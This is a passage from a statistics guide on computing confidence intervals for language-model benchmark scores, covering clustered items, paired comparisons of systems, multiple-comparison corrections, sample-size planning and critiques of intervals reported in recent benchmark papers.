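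For pass/fail items, an analyst can model the sources directly. Bowyer and colleagues give each source its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ. A second parameter, d, controls how similar these pass rates are. Given a source's pass rate, its items are independent, so its number of passes follows a beta-binomial distribution. In this model, ρ = 1/(1 + d).

The analysis draws many pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions, weights each pair by how likely the observed passes are under it, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. Unlike a bootstrap, it gives an interval with nonzero width when every item passes. It was the only method with correct coverage in the clustered simulation, which generated its data from the same priors.

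With few sources, the prior for d matters a lot. Bowyer and colleagues use an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which puts half of its probability on values of ρ above 0.59 and only about 0.01% on values below 0.1. This is reasonable for variants of a template, but the typical ρ on SWE-bench Verified is 0.034, so the prior would tend to make intervals there too wide unless the data were strong enough to outweigh it. An evaluator with results from earlier systems can use them to choose a better prior.

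### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

Earlier results can also provide an estimate of ρ. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from separate data, computing the ordinary interval, and multiplying its width by √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. For ten GSM-Symbolic templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points, and multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2.

To test this, Qiu estimated ρ from the templates of 15 original questions and drew evaluations from the templates of the other 85. Coverage on the clustered designs rose to 93% to 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated ρ from ten earlier submissions, and coverage for the other submissions was 94% to 95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

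Borrowing ρ helps most when there are very few sources. With two repositories, Student's multiplier has one degree of freedom and equals 12.7, so a t interval from the two averages would typically extend more than 70 points on each side. The interval with a borrowed ρ extends about 18 points.

This precision depends on the new system resembling the earlier ones. Leaving out the highest and lowest 5% of submissions, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With two repositories, the borrowed value would make the interval about 16% too narrow if the new system's ρ were 0.073, and about 23% too wide if it were 0.007. Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic, so that test doesn't show whether a ρ estimated from one model holds for another.

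Small pilot studies also estimate ρ poorly. With six pilot questions on GSM-Symbolic, the predicted increase in standard deviation was usually between 38% too small and 20% too large. With 15 questions, the range was 11% too small to 16% too large. On SWE-bench Verified, three earlier submissions were nearly as good as ten for estimating ρ, and their results were already public, so no new runs were needed. The GSM-Symbolic pilot needed 2,560 attempts, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if many evaluations reuse its estimate.

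The correction failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61 across repeated pilots, and coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

### Planning how many sources to use

The same estimates can help an evaluator choose a design before running anything. Suppose the evaluator draws G of T available sources and m of the M tasks from each. Let u be the variance between sources, v the variance between tasks from one source, and a the variance from random attempts. The variance of the average, as an estimate for the whole pool, is

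(1 − G/T) × u/G + (1 − m/M) × v/(Gm) + a/(Gm).

The factors in brackets account for how much of the pool the evaluation uses. If the evaluation includes every source, the first term is zero, because the choice of sources can't vary. Leaving out these factors made Qiu's predictions wrong by 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and by 25% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified. But an evaluator who wants to generalise to new repositories should leave them out, because the supply of sources is practically unlimited.

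On GSM-Symbolic, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10. An evaluator who could accept a standard deviation of at most 4 points would need 50 templates with two problems each. On SWE-bench Verified, 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave about as precise an average as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly more precise average than 40 random tasks, because only ten repositories had enough tasks and using eight of them kept the mix of repositories stable.

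Taking equal numbers of tasks from repositories of different sizes also made the average score three to four points lower than the average over all 500 tasks. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this bias, which a wider interval does not correct.

### What counts as a source

Tasks often have sources at more than one level. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, each of which appears at two or three difficulty levels. Qiu first separated pilot and test templates within each level, and found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test data. When Qiu separated the templates by original question instead, the results for single attempts did not change. For pass@16, coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%, although part of the drop may be because the new pilot had fewer distinct questions.

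Treating templates as independent when they share an original question makes standard errors too small. Grouping more coarsely than necessary leaves fewer clusters and usually widens the intervals, and with very few clusters the standard error may be badly underestimated. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb for choosing the level. One is to use the coarsest practical level. The other, which they consider more cautious, is to use the level that gives the largest standard error.

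A grouping can also explain much of the variance without making the scores dependent. Qiu demonstrated this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Treating each combination as a source gave ρ = 0.40. When each simulated evaluation took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, the standard deviation increased by a factor of 2.87, fairly close to the 3.14 that the design effect predicted. Widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

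The scores varied because some evaluations happened to contain more hard problems than others, so these results are not strong evidence of dependence. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage without correction. The design effect formula fits whenever a grouping explains variance, so a good fit does not show why the groups differ. On SWE-bench Verified, allowing for task difficulty lowered the median ρ from 0.034 to 0.012.

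Qiu therefore advises fixing the mix of difficulty and subject first, then estimating ρ for whatever would still change in a new version of the evaluation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions, as clusters. With this correction, the benchmark is too small to separate five or six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in its top ten. The correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of possible subjects. If every new version of the exam would cover the same 14 in the same proportions, differences between subjects add no uncertainty to the average, and the evaluator should look for clusters within each subject.

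## Comparing two or more systems

Most decisions based on an evaluation compare systems, such as choosing which model to deploy or checking whether a new version beats the old one. The quantity to estimate is then the difference between the two systems' true average scores. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on how much the systems succeed and fail on the same items, which separate intervals for the two averages don't show.

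### Overlapping intervals

Two systems can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean a tie. Suppose two models score around 70% on the same 500 questions. Each average has a standard error of 2.05 points, so each interval extends 4.0 points to either side, and the intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 8.0 points apart. If the two sets of scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √2 × 2.05 = 2.9 points, and a gap of 5.7 points would be significant. The same questions are usually hard for different models, which makes their scores positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 4.0 points would be significant.

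Treating two systems as different only when their intervals don't overlap therefore misses many real differences. With that correlation and a true gap of 6 points, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero 83% of the time, while the separate intervals fail to overlap only 16% of the time. But when two normal intervals don't overlap, the normal interval for the difference also excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

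Wang points out that one error bar per model generally isn't enough to compare the models on a leaderboard. Two versions of one model may give nearly the same answers, so a small gap between their scores can be meaningful, even though the same gap between either version and an unrelated model may be noise.

### Subtracting item by item

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same eight tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

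| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.550 |
| A − B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.125 |

The separate t intervals, 0.57 to 0.78 for A and 0.35 to 0.75 for B, overlap widely. Welch's method, which treats the two rows as unrelated samples, gives an interval of −0.09 to 0.34 for the difference. A paired analysis computes an ordinary t interval from the bottom row. This interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257 and is about 40% narrower than Welch's.

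The gain comes from the correlation between the rows. If the systems' scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation r, the variance of the item-by-item differences is

s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B.

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. When the two standard deviations are equal, the variance is 2s²(1 − r), so pairing reduces the unpaired variance, 2s², by a fraction r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of items would. In the example, r is 0.82, and pairing cuts the variance from 0.076 to 0.025.

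A paired interval from n items has n − 1 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired one can have up to 2n − 2, so the paired interval's t multiplier can be slightly larger. With eight items, the multipliers are 2.365 for the paired interval and 2.145 for the unpaired one. When the standard deviations are equal, pairing then gives a narrower interval only if the correlation r between the two systems' scores is above about 0.18. With 50 items, a correlation of 0.03 is enough.

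If each system attempts each item several times, the evaluator averages each system's scores on that item before subtracting one system's average from the other's. If items share sources, the differences need clustered standard errors, just as a single system's scores do.

Subtraction also cancels a grader's errors when they affect both systems equally. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, relies on this to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and also compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model, which should differ by about zero. Subtraction doesn't remove errors that favour one system. For example, Arawjo notes that language-model judges can prefer longer answers, which would repeatedly raise the wordier system's scores.

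### One set of scores, two verdicts

The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.158, so the standard error of their average is 0.158/√8 = 0.056. The last column below shows how often each method would find a difference between equally good systems if the differences were normally distributed.

| Interval for A − B | Lower end | Upper end | Excludes zero? | False positives with eight items |
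|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | −0.007 | 0.257 | No | 5% |
| Normal | 0.015 | 0.235 | Yes | 9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | about 0.02 | about 0.23 | Yes | about 11% |

An evaluator using the normal interval or the bootstrap would conclude that A is significantly better, but one using t would not. The t interval is the most trustworthy here, since the differences show no long tail and the other two intervals exclude zero only because they are too narrow for eight items.

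A check that doesn't assume normality supports this. If the agents were equally good and the differences symmetric around zero, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 256 possible patterns of signs, 26 give an average at least as far from zero as 0.125, so the p-value is 0.10, compared with 0.06 from the t-test.

A careful evaluator would report the lead of 0.125 with its t interval and say that the results favour A but don't rule out equal performance. They would not call the agents equal, because a true lead of 0.25 fits the data as well as a lead of zero. A developer who has to choose today and has no reason to prefer B should still choose A.

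The evaluator would need more tasks to claim that A is better. If the true lead and standard deviation match the observed ones, 15 tasks give about an 80% chance of a significant result. But the observed lead may be partly luck, and if the true lead is half as large, the same chance requires just over 50 tasks. The evaluator should fix the number of tasks and the method in advance, because adding tasks only when a result narrowly misses significance produces extra false positives.

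### Differences in fractional and rubric scores

Arawjo's simulations covered paired differences as well as single averages, with 300 samples for each combination of settings. Arawjo varied the correlation between systems from almost 0 to 0.95 and set the true difference to 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. The pass/fail tests also included specially chosen patterns of disagreement.

| Score type | Method | Coverage, n = 15 | Coverage, n = 100 | Lowest in any combination |
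|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Fractional | t | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Fractional | Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Rubric | Percentile bootstrap | 91.3% | 94.6% | 70.3% |
| Rubric | t | 94.2% | 95.1% | 74.0% |
| Rubric | Logit-t | 94.9% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Pass/fail | Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| Pass/fail | Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% |

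For fractional scores, the t interval's average coverage is almost exactly right, even with 15 items. The percentile bootstrap's intervals are too narrow, which alone would reduce coverage to 92.1% with 15 normally distributed differences and 94.6% with 100. This explains nearly all of its shortfall. Logit-t offers little improvement over t, because an average difference usually lies near the middle of its possible range, from −1 to 1, where the limits of the scale hardly matter.

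This is a large improvement on single averages, for which t intervals had only 87.9% coverage with 15 fractional scores. Subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes much of the skewness that caused the low coverage. If two systems could swap places without changing the joint distribution of their scores, A − B would have the same distribution as B − A, so the differences would be symmetric however skewed the scores were.

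Subtraction doesn't help when one system has failures that the other lacks, and it can even create skewness. Suppose A and B get nearly the same score on every task, except that B fails completely on one task in twenty. Each system's scores may be spread widely and evenly, but most of the differences are close to zero and a few are large, so their skewness can be around 4. A sample of 15 tasks has a 46% chance of containing none of B's failures. In that case, both the t and bootstrap paired intervals are narrow, close to zero and miss the true average difference.

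Arawjo's averages provide little evidence about this case, because Arawjo created true differences by shifting one system's scores, which leaves the two distributions with roughly the same shape. The near-perfect figures for t therefore apply best to similar systems, such as two versions of a prompt. For dissimilar systems, plotting the differences is a useful check.

### Differences in pass/fail scores

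On a pass/fail item, the difference B − A is 1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Only the items where the results differ help show which system is better, and there may be very few of them.

In one of Arawjo's scenarios, both systems pass 90% of items, B alone passes another 8%, and A never passes an item that B fails. With 15 items, there is a 29% chance that the two systems agree on every item, which makes all the differences between their scores zero. The t and bootstrap intervals shrink to a single point whenever all the values are identical, so here they contain only zero and miss the true gap of 8 percentage points.

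Resampling also goes wrong when two systems disagree on only a few tasks and every disagreement favours the same system. Suppose B passes four of 15 tasks that A fails, and A passes none that B fails. No resample can then include a task that only A passes. The percentile bootstrap interval for B's lead runs from about 0.07 to 0.5, and the t interval from 0.01 to 0.52. Both intervals exclude zero, yet if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the same system 12.5% of the time.

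This problem becomes smaller when there are many disagreements in both directions. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the normal formula and a sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, then give nearly the same answer.

The Bonett-Price interval adds two invented items, one that only A passes and one that only B passes. Let f be the number of real items that only A passes, g the number that only B passes and n the number of items. The adjusted shares are

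p_A = (f + 1)/(n + 2) and p_B = (g + 1)/(n + 2),

and the interval for B's lead is

(p_B − p_A) ± 1.96 × √{ [p_A + p_B − (p_B − p_A)²] / (n + 2) }.

For the four one-sided disagreements, p_A is 1/17 and p_B is 5/17, so the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.49 and includes zero. When there are no disagreements, the interval extends 16 percentage points to each side of zero with 15 items and about 3 with 100 items.

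Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed this method as an easy calculation that performs about as well as the best methods. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, had already reported that the standard methods have poor coverage and can give limits outside the possible range.

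Arawjo's results support the adjustment. Its lowest coverage, 91.7%, could be due to chance, because with 300 samples per combination even a method with exactly 95% coverage could fall to about 90% somewhere. In small samples the adjusted intervals are wider than necessary, with 99.2% coverage instead of the intended 95%. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel, 2016) describes an earlier simulation in which coverage fell below 95% as samples grew, although the interval was narrower than those from two well-known methods.

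The bootstrap's 62.9% coverage partly reflects Arawjo's choice of scenarios, twelve of which put most or all of the disagreements on one side. On real benchmark results, its coverage was 83.0% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100, compared with 98.2% and 96.8% for Bonett-Price. When the systems were equally good, the bootstrap gave a significant difference only 2.9% of the time on average, though 11% in the worst scenario. Such tests count an interval containing only zero as correct, but publishing that interval after 15 items would be very misleading.

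Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that models both pass rates and the correlation between them. It did well in their simulations, which drew the true values from the same prior that the interval uses. Its average coverage was also adequate in Arawjo's tests, but its worst-case coverage was slightly below Bonett-Price's, and the interval performed worse above about 125 items. It probably declines because it weights random draws from the prior, as the Bayesian model for clustered items does, and with more data fewer draws fit well enough to get much weight. Bonett-Price is the better default because it needs only f, g and n.

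### Wang's measurements of evaluation noise

Pairing removes differences in difficulty that both systems share, but it can't remove the chance variation between attempts. Suppose each system makes k attempts at each of N items. Let v be the variance between items in the expected difference, and w_A and w_B the average variances between attempts. The average difference then has variance

[v + (w_A + w_B)/k] / N.

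Pairing reduces v, and repeated attempts reduce the second term. Wang estimated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The table gives the difference typically needed for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points |
| Unpaired, attempts averaged | 8 points |
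| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, attempts averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Either step alone leaves one large source of noise in place. Together they make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

This happens because most of the variation that remains after pairing usually comes from chance differences between attempts. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from single attempts. Which source is larger depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation came from attempts at a temperature of 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

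Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired bootstrap did not detect a difference between them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions from each run raised this to 3.5. The conclusion applies to those two runs, not to their training methods in general.

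When only published averages are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about equal to the standard error of one system's score. A correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' scores on each question would give this result. So would a simple model in which both systems have the same chance of success on any given question, and that chance varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average pass rate. For a pass rate of 70% on 500 questions, the rule gives the threshold of 4.0 points used earlier.

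The rule fits most of the benchmarks Wang examined, but all of them score answers for correctness. It fails for multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing. Wang also did not account for questions that share a source. Evaluators with item-level results should compute the paired standard error directly.

Averaging many attempts can also make a trivial difference significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. With one attempt per question, the difference has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to reveal a one-point lead. With enough attempts, that one-point lead becomes certain. But if each model instead answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would get every question right.

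### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can use the same variances to choose a sample size. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v + w_A/k_A + w_B/k_B) / δ²,

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of attempts per item. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance. The 0.84 is there because a true difference exactly at the threshold would be detected only half the time. For that reason, the HumanEval differences above would have to be about 43% larger to be detected with 80% probability.

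Miller works through a case in which evaluators read each model's probability of answering correctly instead of sampling answers, so w_A and w_B are zero. Each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. The variance of the differences, v, is therefore 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and a three-point difference requires 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.03² = 727 questions. Miller makes an arithmetic slip and gives v as 1/9, which leads to the figure of 969 questions quoted earlier.

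If the models have to produce answers, the required number of questions is much higher. With one pass/fail attempt per question, w_A and w_B are each 1/6, and the formula gives about 3,630 questions. Ten attempts per question reduce this to about 1,020.

Small evaluations can detect only large differences. The next table uses Wang's rule of thumb for a paired analysis of two models with pass rates near 50% and one attempt per item.

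| Items | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 31 points |
| 50 | about 20 points |
| 100 | about 14 points |
| 200 | about 10 points |
| 1,000 | about 4 points |

With 20 items, the t multiplier raises the first figure by another point or two. That increase is much smaller than the gap between 31 points and the two- or three-point differences that evaluators often want to detect. The choice between t and the bootstrap can still lead to a false claim in such a study, but neither method makes the study precise enough to detect differences that small.

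The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. Earlier item-level results from two similar systems can be used to estimate the variance. A pilot study's observed lead is a poor choice for δ, because evaluators tend to follow up the pilots that happened to look promising.

### More than two systems

Five systems make ten pairs, and ten make 45. If five systems are equally good and equally similar to one another, at least one of the ten ordinary 95% intervals for the pairwise differences will exclude zero about 29% of the time. An evaluator who picks the largest gap and quotes its ordinary interval is likely to overstate the evidence.

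The Šidák correction raises the confidence level of each interval so that all m intervals contain their true values at least 95% of the time. Each interval's level is 0.95^(1/m), which is 99.49% for ten comparisons. With 20 items, this raises the t multiplier from 2.09 to 3.16, making each interval about 50% wider. The calculation is exact for independent comparisons and gives slightly wider intervals than necessary for correlated normal ones.

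The choice between t and the percentile bootstrap matters more at higher confidence levels, as in the ranking of eight algorithms by Jordan and colleagues. With 20 normally distributed differences, a 99.49% percentile interval would miss the true mean difference about 1.3% of the time instead of 0.5%.

Resampling can in principle give narrower intervals than Šidák's correction by using the correlations between comparisons. The max-T method resamples the items many times. For each resample, it computes a t statistic for every pair of systems and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the multiplier for all the intervals. This multiplier can be smaller than Šidák's when many comparisons overlap heavily.

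Arawjo found no such gain in small samples. For fractional scores, the max-T intervals were on average about a tenth wider than Šidák's. For pass/fail scores with 15 items, the max-T intervals were all correct at once only 78% of the time, again because of lopsided disagreements. With Šidák's correction, applied to Bonett-Price intervals for pass/fail scores and logit-t intervals for fractional ones, the intervals were all correct at once at least 95% of the time on average at every sample size. Max-T became the more accurate method at around 200 items.

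For p-values, evaluators can gain some power by testing in steps. Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between comparisons. With three systems, once evaluators conclude that A and B differ, C can equal at most one of them, so at most one of the two remaining comparisons can be a false positive. Evaluators can therefore test each at the full 5% level. The Romano-Wolf procedure is a stepwise version of max-T that recalculates the threshold after each round of rejections.

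Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer than 30 or whenever a system has fewer than five results of its less common kind. The choice makes little difference to power. For fractional scores, Romano-Wolf separated the best system from all the others in 41.5% of simulations, Shaffer's procedure in 41.6%, and the simple Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, in 39.3%.

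In *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, Bestgen (2022) argues against such corrections for intervals because an interval describes the uncertainty of an estimate and is not meant as a test. In his comparison of five programs that detect opinions in laptop reviews, one led another by almost 0.05 in accuracy, with an uncorrected interval of 0.013 to 0.08. He reads this as an improvement that could be substantial or negligible, which is more informative than the word "significant". His argument works for a comparison chosen in advance, but it is weaker when someone picks the most impressive of the ten intervals, because that selection favours gaps that chance has enlarged.

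Evaluators can also plan fewer comparisons. Testing nine new systems against one baseline takes nine comparisons instead of the 45 among all ten. In large samples, Šidák's correction widens the intervals by 41% for nine comparisons, instead of 66% for 45. Detecting a given difference with 80% probability takes about 1.7 times as many items as it would with a single comparison, instead of 2.1 times.

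## How published evaluations compute their intervals

Many published evaluations give no interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Arawjo cites its finding that only 16% of them report any statistics.

### What the 16% counts

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an automated screening of abstracts reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer noted the statistical methods used to aggregate and compare results. The reviewers found an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test in about 71 of the 445 papers (16%).

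A paper could meet this standard without reporting a confidence interval. In a worked example, the review credits GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with reporting standard deviations over several runs. These measure how much repeated runs differ, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Probably fewer than 16% of papers, therefore, report an interval for the mean over all similar tasks.

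The count has some error. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even if reviewers had overlooked the statistics in a tenth of the papers that had them, the true share would be only about 18%. The review's scope is a bigger limitation. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, so it is weak evidence of practice in 2026.

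A count of methods, such as the 16% figure, shows how often readers lack the information to judge a difference. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the figure does not mean every reported difference is noise. To find out how many conclusions are wrong, someone would have to recompute the intervals from the scores.

An interval for the mean over all similar tasks assumes that the benchmark's items represent those tasks. Only 7% of the benchmarks in the review selected all their items at random, while 12% relied entirely on easily obtained data and another 27% relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators, where the questions use numbers that are easy to work with. An interval computed from those questions could be very narrow and still exclude a model's accuracy on larger numbers.

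About 41% of the benchmarks score answers only by exact match. Each answer is then pass/fail, so the Wilson interval suits these scores better than t or the bootstrap. About 80% of the benchmarks report scores for subsets of their items, where samples are smaller and the choice of interval matters more.

### Five papers from 2026

Five recent papers show the range of practice, though not how common each choice is. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model by making some words more likely and others less likely throughout its answers. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out long data analyses. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests models as the software behind a ticket machine. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*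 (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether models playing human participants reproduce the results of psychology experiments. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates difficult customer-service tasks for agents.

| Source | Unit resampled | Number of units | Target quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Question | 45 in the smallest test | Accuracy on similar questions |
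| Xu and colleagues | Task, with all its requests | 68 in total, 3 to 19 per domain | Accuracy on similar tasks |
| Hendriks | Case, with both models' scores | 238 or 955 | Difference between two models on similar cases |
| Liu and colleagues | Single response | Responses from 6,588 simulated participants | Agreement with humans on the same 12 studies |
| Keren and colleagues | None | 50 or 114 tasks per domain | Success rate on similar tasks |

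### A gain of three questions

Cohen and colleagues use 45 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The original model answered 10 correctly (22.2%) and the adapted model 13 (28.9%). They report a margin of ±13.33 points for both scores, computed with a percentile bootstrap. Student's t would give margins of ±12.6 and ±13.8 points, so the choice of method makes no practical difference here.

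The margins are identical because the average of 45 pass/fail answers can change only in steps of 2.22 points, and 13.33 points is six steps. The symmetric margin also hides some skewness. For the original model, the percentile interval should run from 11.1% to 35.6%, which is five steps below the average and six above.

A net gain of three questions is too small to support the paper's claim that GPQA is one of the two benchmarks where the gain is clearest. The evidence would be strongest if the adapted model kept all ten of the original model's correct answers and added three. Even then, if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all three would favour the same one 25% of the time. The gain on 5,000 mathematics problems, from 30.3% to 33.1%, is much more convincing, because even the two models' separate intervals don't overlap.

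### Three tasks in a domain

Each of the 68 tasks in *LongDS-Bench* is a conversation of about 33 requests, and later requests depend on earlier ones. Xu and colleagues therefore resample whole tasks. GPT-5.4 correctly handled 20.8% of the roughly 390 requests that return to an earlier stage of the analysis, with an interval of 13.5% to 29.0%. Treating these requests as independent would have given an interval about half as wide.

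For the average over all 68 tasks, a t interval would be only about 3% wider than the bootstrap interval. But the Sports domain has only three tasks, so its bootstrap percentile interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, as it does with three training seeds. The interval is 4.8% to 14.3% for GPT-5.4 and 17.1% to 59.5% for Kimi-K2.6. These don't overlap, so a reader could easily conclude that Kimi is better at sports analysis.

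With three tasks, the two ends of the interval are two of the scores, and the average gives the third, so t intervals can be computed. They run from about −2% to 23% for GPT-5.4 and from about −25% to 90% for Kimi. A paired t interval for the difference would include zero regardless of which scores came from the same task. Here, using Student's t does change the conclusion, from an apparent lead for one model to almost no information about which is better.

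Two features of the benchmark affect the overall intervals more than the choice of method does. First, GPT-5.4's scores differ by domain, from 78% in Education to 29% in Geoscience, and resampling all 68 tasks together lets the mix of domains vary. If a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix, the margin for GPT-5.4's overall score should be about 5.5 points instead of 7.4. Second, some tasks share a source, since they come from at most 36 competitions and datasets. If the intraclass correlation within sources is 0.5, the intervals should be about 20% wider.

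### A gain that is significant only with more cases

Hendriks fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters and compared it with the original on 238 cases kept out of training. The gain was 1.97 points out of 100, with a paired bootstrap interval of −0.17 to 4.16. On all 955 cases, the gain was 1.72 points, with an interval of 0.72 to 2.74, which excludes zero because the larger sample makes it narrower. A t interval would be less than 1% wider in either comparison.

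The average over the larger sample also estimates something different, because that sample includes the 717 cases that supplied the training examples. Hendriks therefore treats the other 238 cases as the main test of performance on new cases. The two gains imply an improvement of about 1.6 points on the 717 cases, slightly less than on the 238, so there is little sign that memorisation inflated the result.

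Both intervals treat the cases as independent, but the benchmark creates them by filling templates with data from six transit systems, and some scenarios appear in all six. If every scenario appeared in all six, and the gains on its six versions had an intraclass correlation of about 0.4, the 955-case interval would also include zero.

The intervals also describe only the models already trained, as Hendriks notes. For a smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, three training seeds gave gains of 2.6, 7.9 and 10.6 points. A percentile bootstrap over these seeds would run from 2.6 to 10.6, while a t interval runs from −3.0 to 17.1. The choice of method would therefore determine whether the interval for the average gain over new training runs excludes zero.

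The settings used to run a model can affect its score as much as the sampling of cases. Qwen3.8 scored 3.6 points below the older Qwen3.5 when both used the same settings, but the gap was 0.9 points when each used its own best settings. The larger gap was partly due to a limit on output length, which cut off Qwen3.8's longer reasoning before it could submit an answer.

### Ten models or twelve studies

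Liu and colleagues use simulated participants who often give several responses each. Their bootstrap resamples individual responses, and they warn that the resulting standard errors ignore the dependence between responses from the same participant. A t multiplier would not correct for this dependence. Ignoring it can make the standard errors too small, or too large when the result is a difference between two answers from the same participant.

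The same paper shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It compares telling the model only to act as a human participant with also giving it details such as age and education. Its main measure, from 0 to 1, is how closely the simulated and human results agree on whether an effect exists and in which direction. Adding the details raised this measure by 0.034 on average.

| Unit | Number | Published result | t interval |
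|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | Significant in a rank test, p about 0.01 | 0.014 to 0.054 |
| Study | 12 | Bootstrap interval of −0.008 to 0.076 | about −0.015 to 0.083 |

With models as the unit, the analysis estimates the average gain for similar models on these 12 studies and shows a clear improvement. With studies as the unit, it estimates the average gain for these ten models on similar studies, and the result is inconclusive. Switching between t and the published method changes neither conclusion. The analysis by study is the more relevant one for a researcher who plans to simulate a new experiment.

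### Results without error bars

Keren and colleagues give no intervals in their main results, which compare agents on an existing benchmark and on new tasks designed to be harder. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, rough intervals can be calculated from the success rates and the number of tasks. In the airline domain, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 72% on 50 old tasks to 34% on 50 new ones. Even if each task was attempted only once, the 95% interval for this drop is about 20 to 56 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72% to 64%, and the same calculation gives an interval of about −10 to 26 points for its drop.

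The paper's general claim that the new tasks are harder does not depend on the smaller drops. Success rates fell in 31 of the 33 combinations of agent, simulated customer and domain. These comparisons are not independent, because they share tasks, but several drops are far too large to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. With 50 tasks, the choice between a t and a normal interval would not matter.

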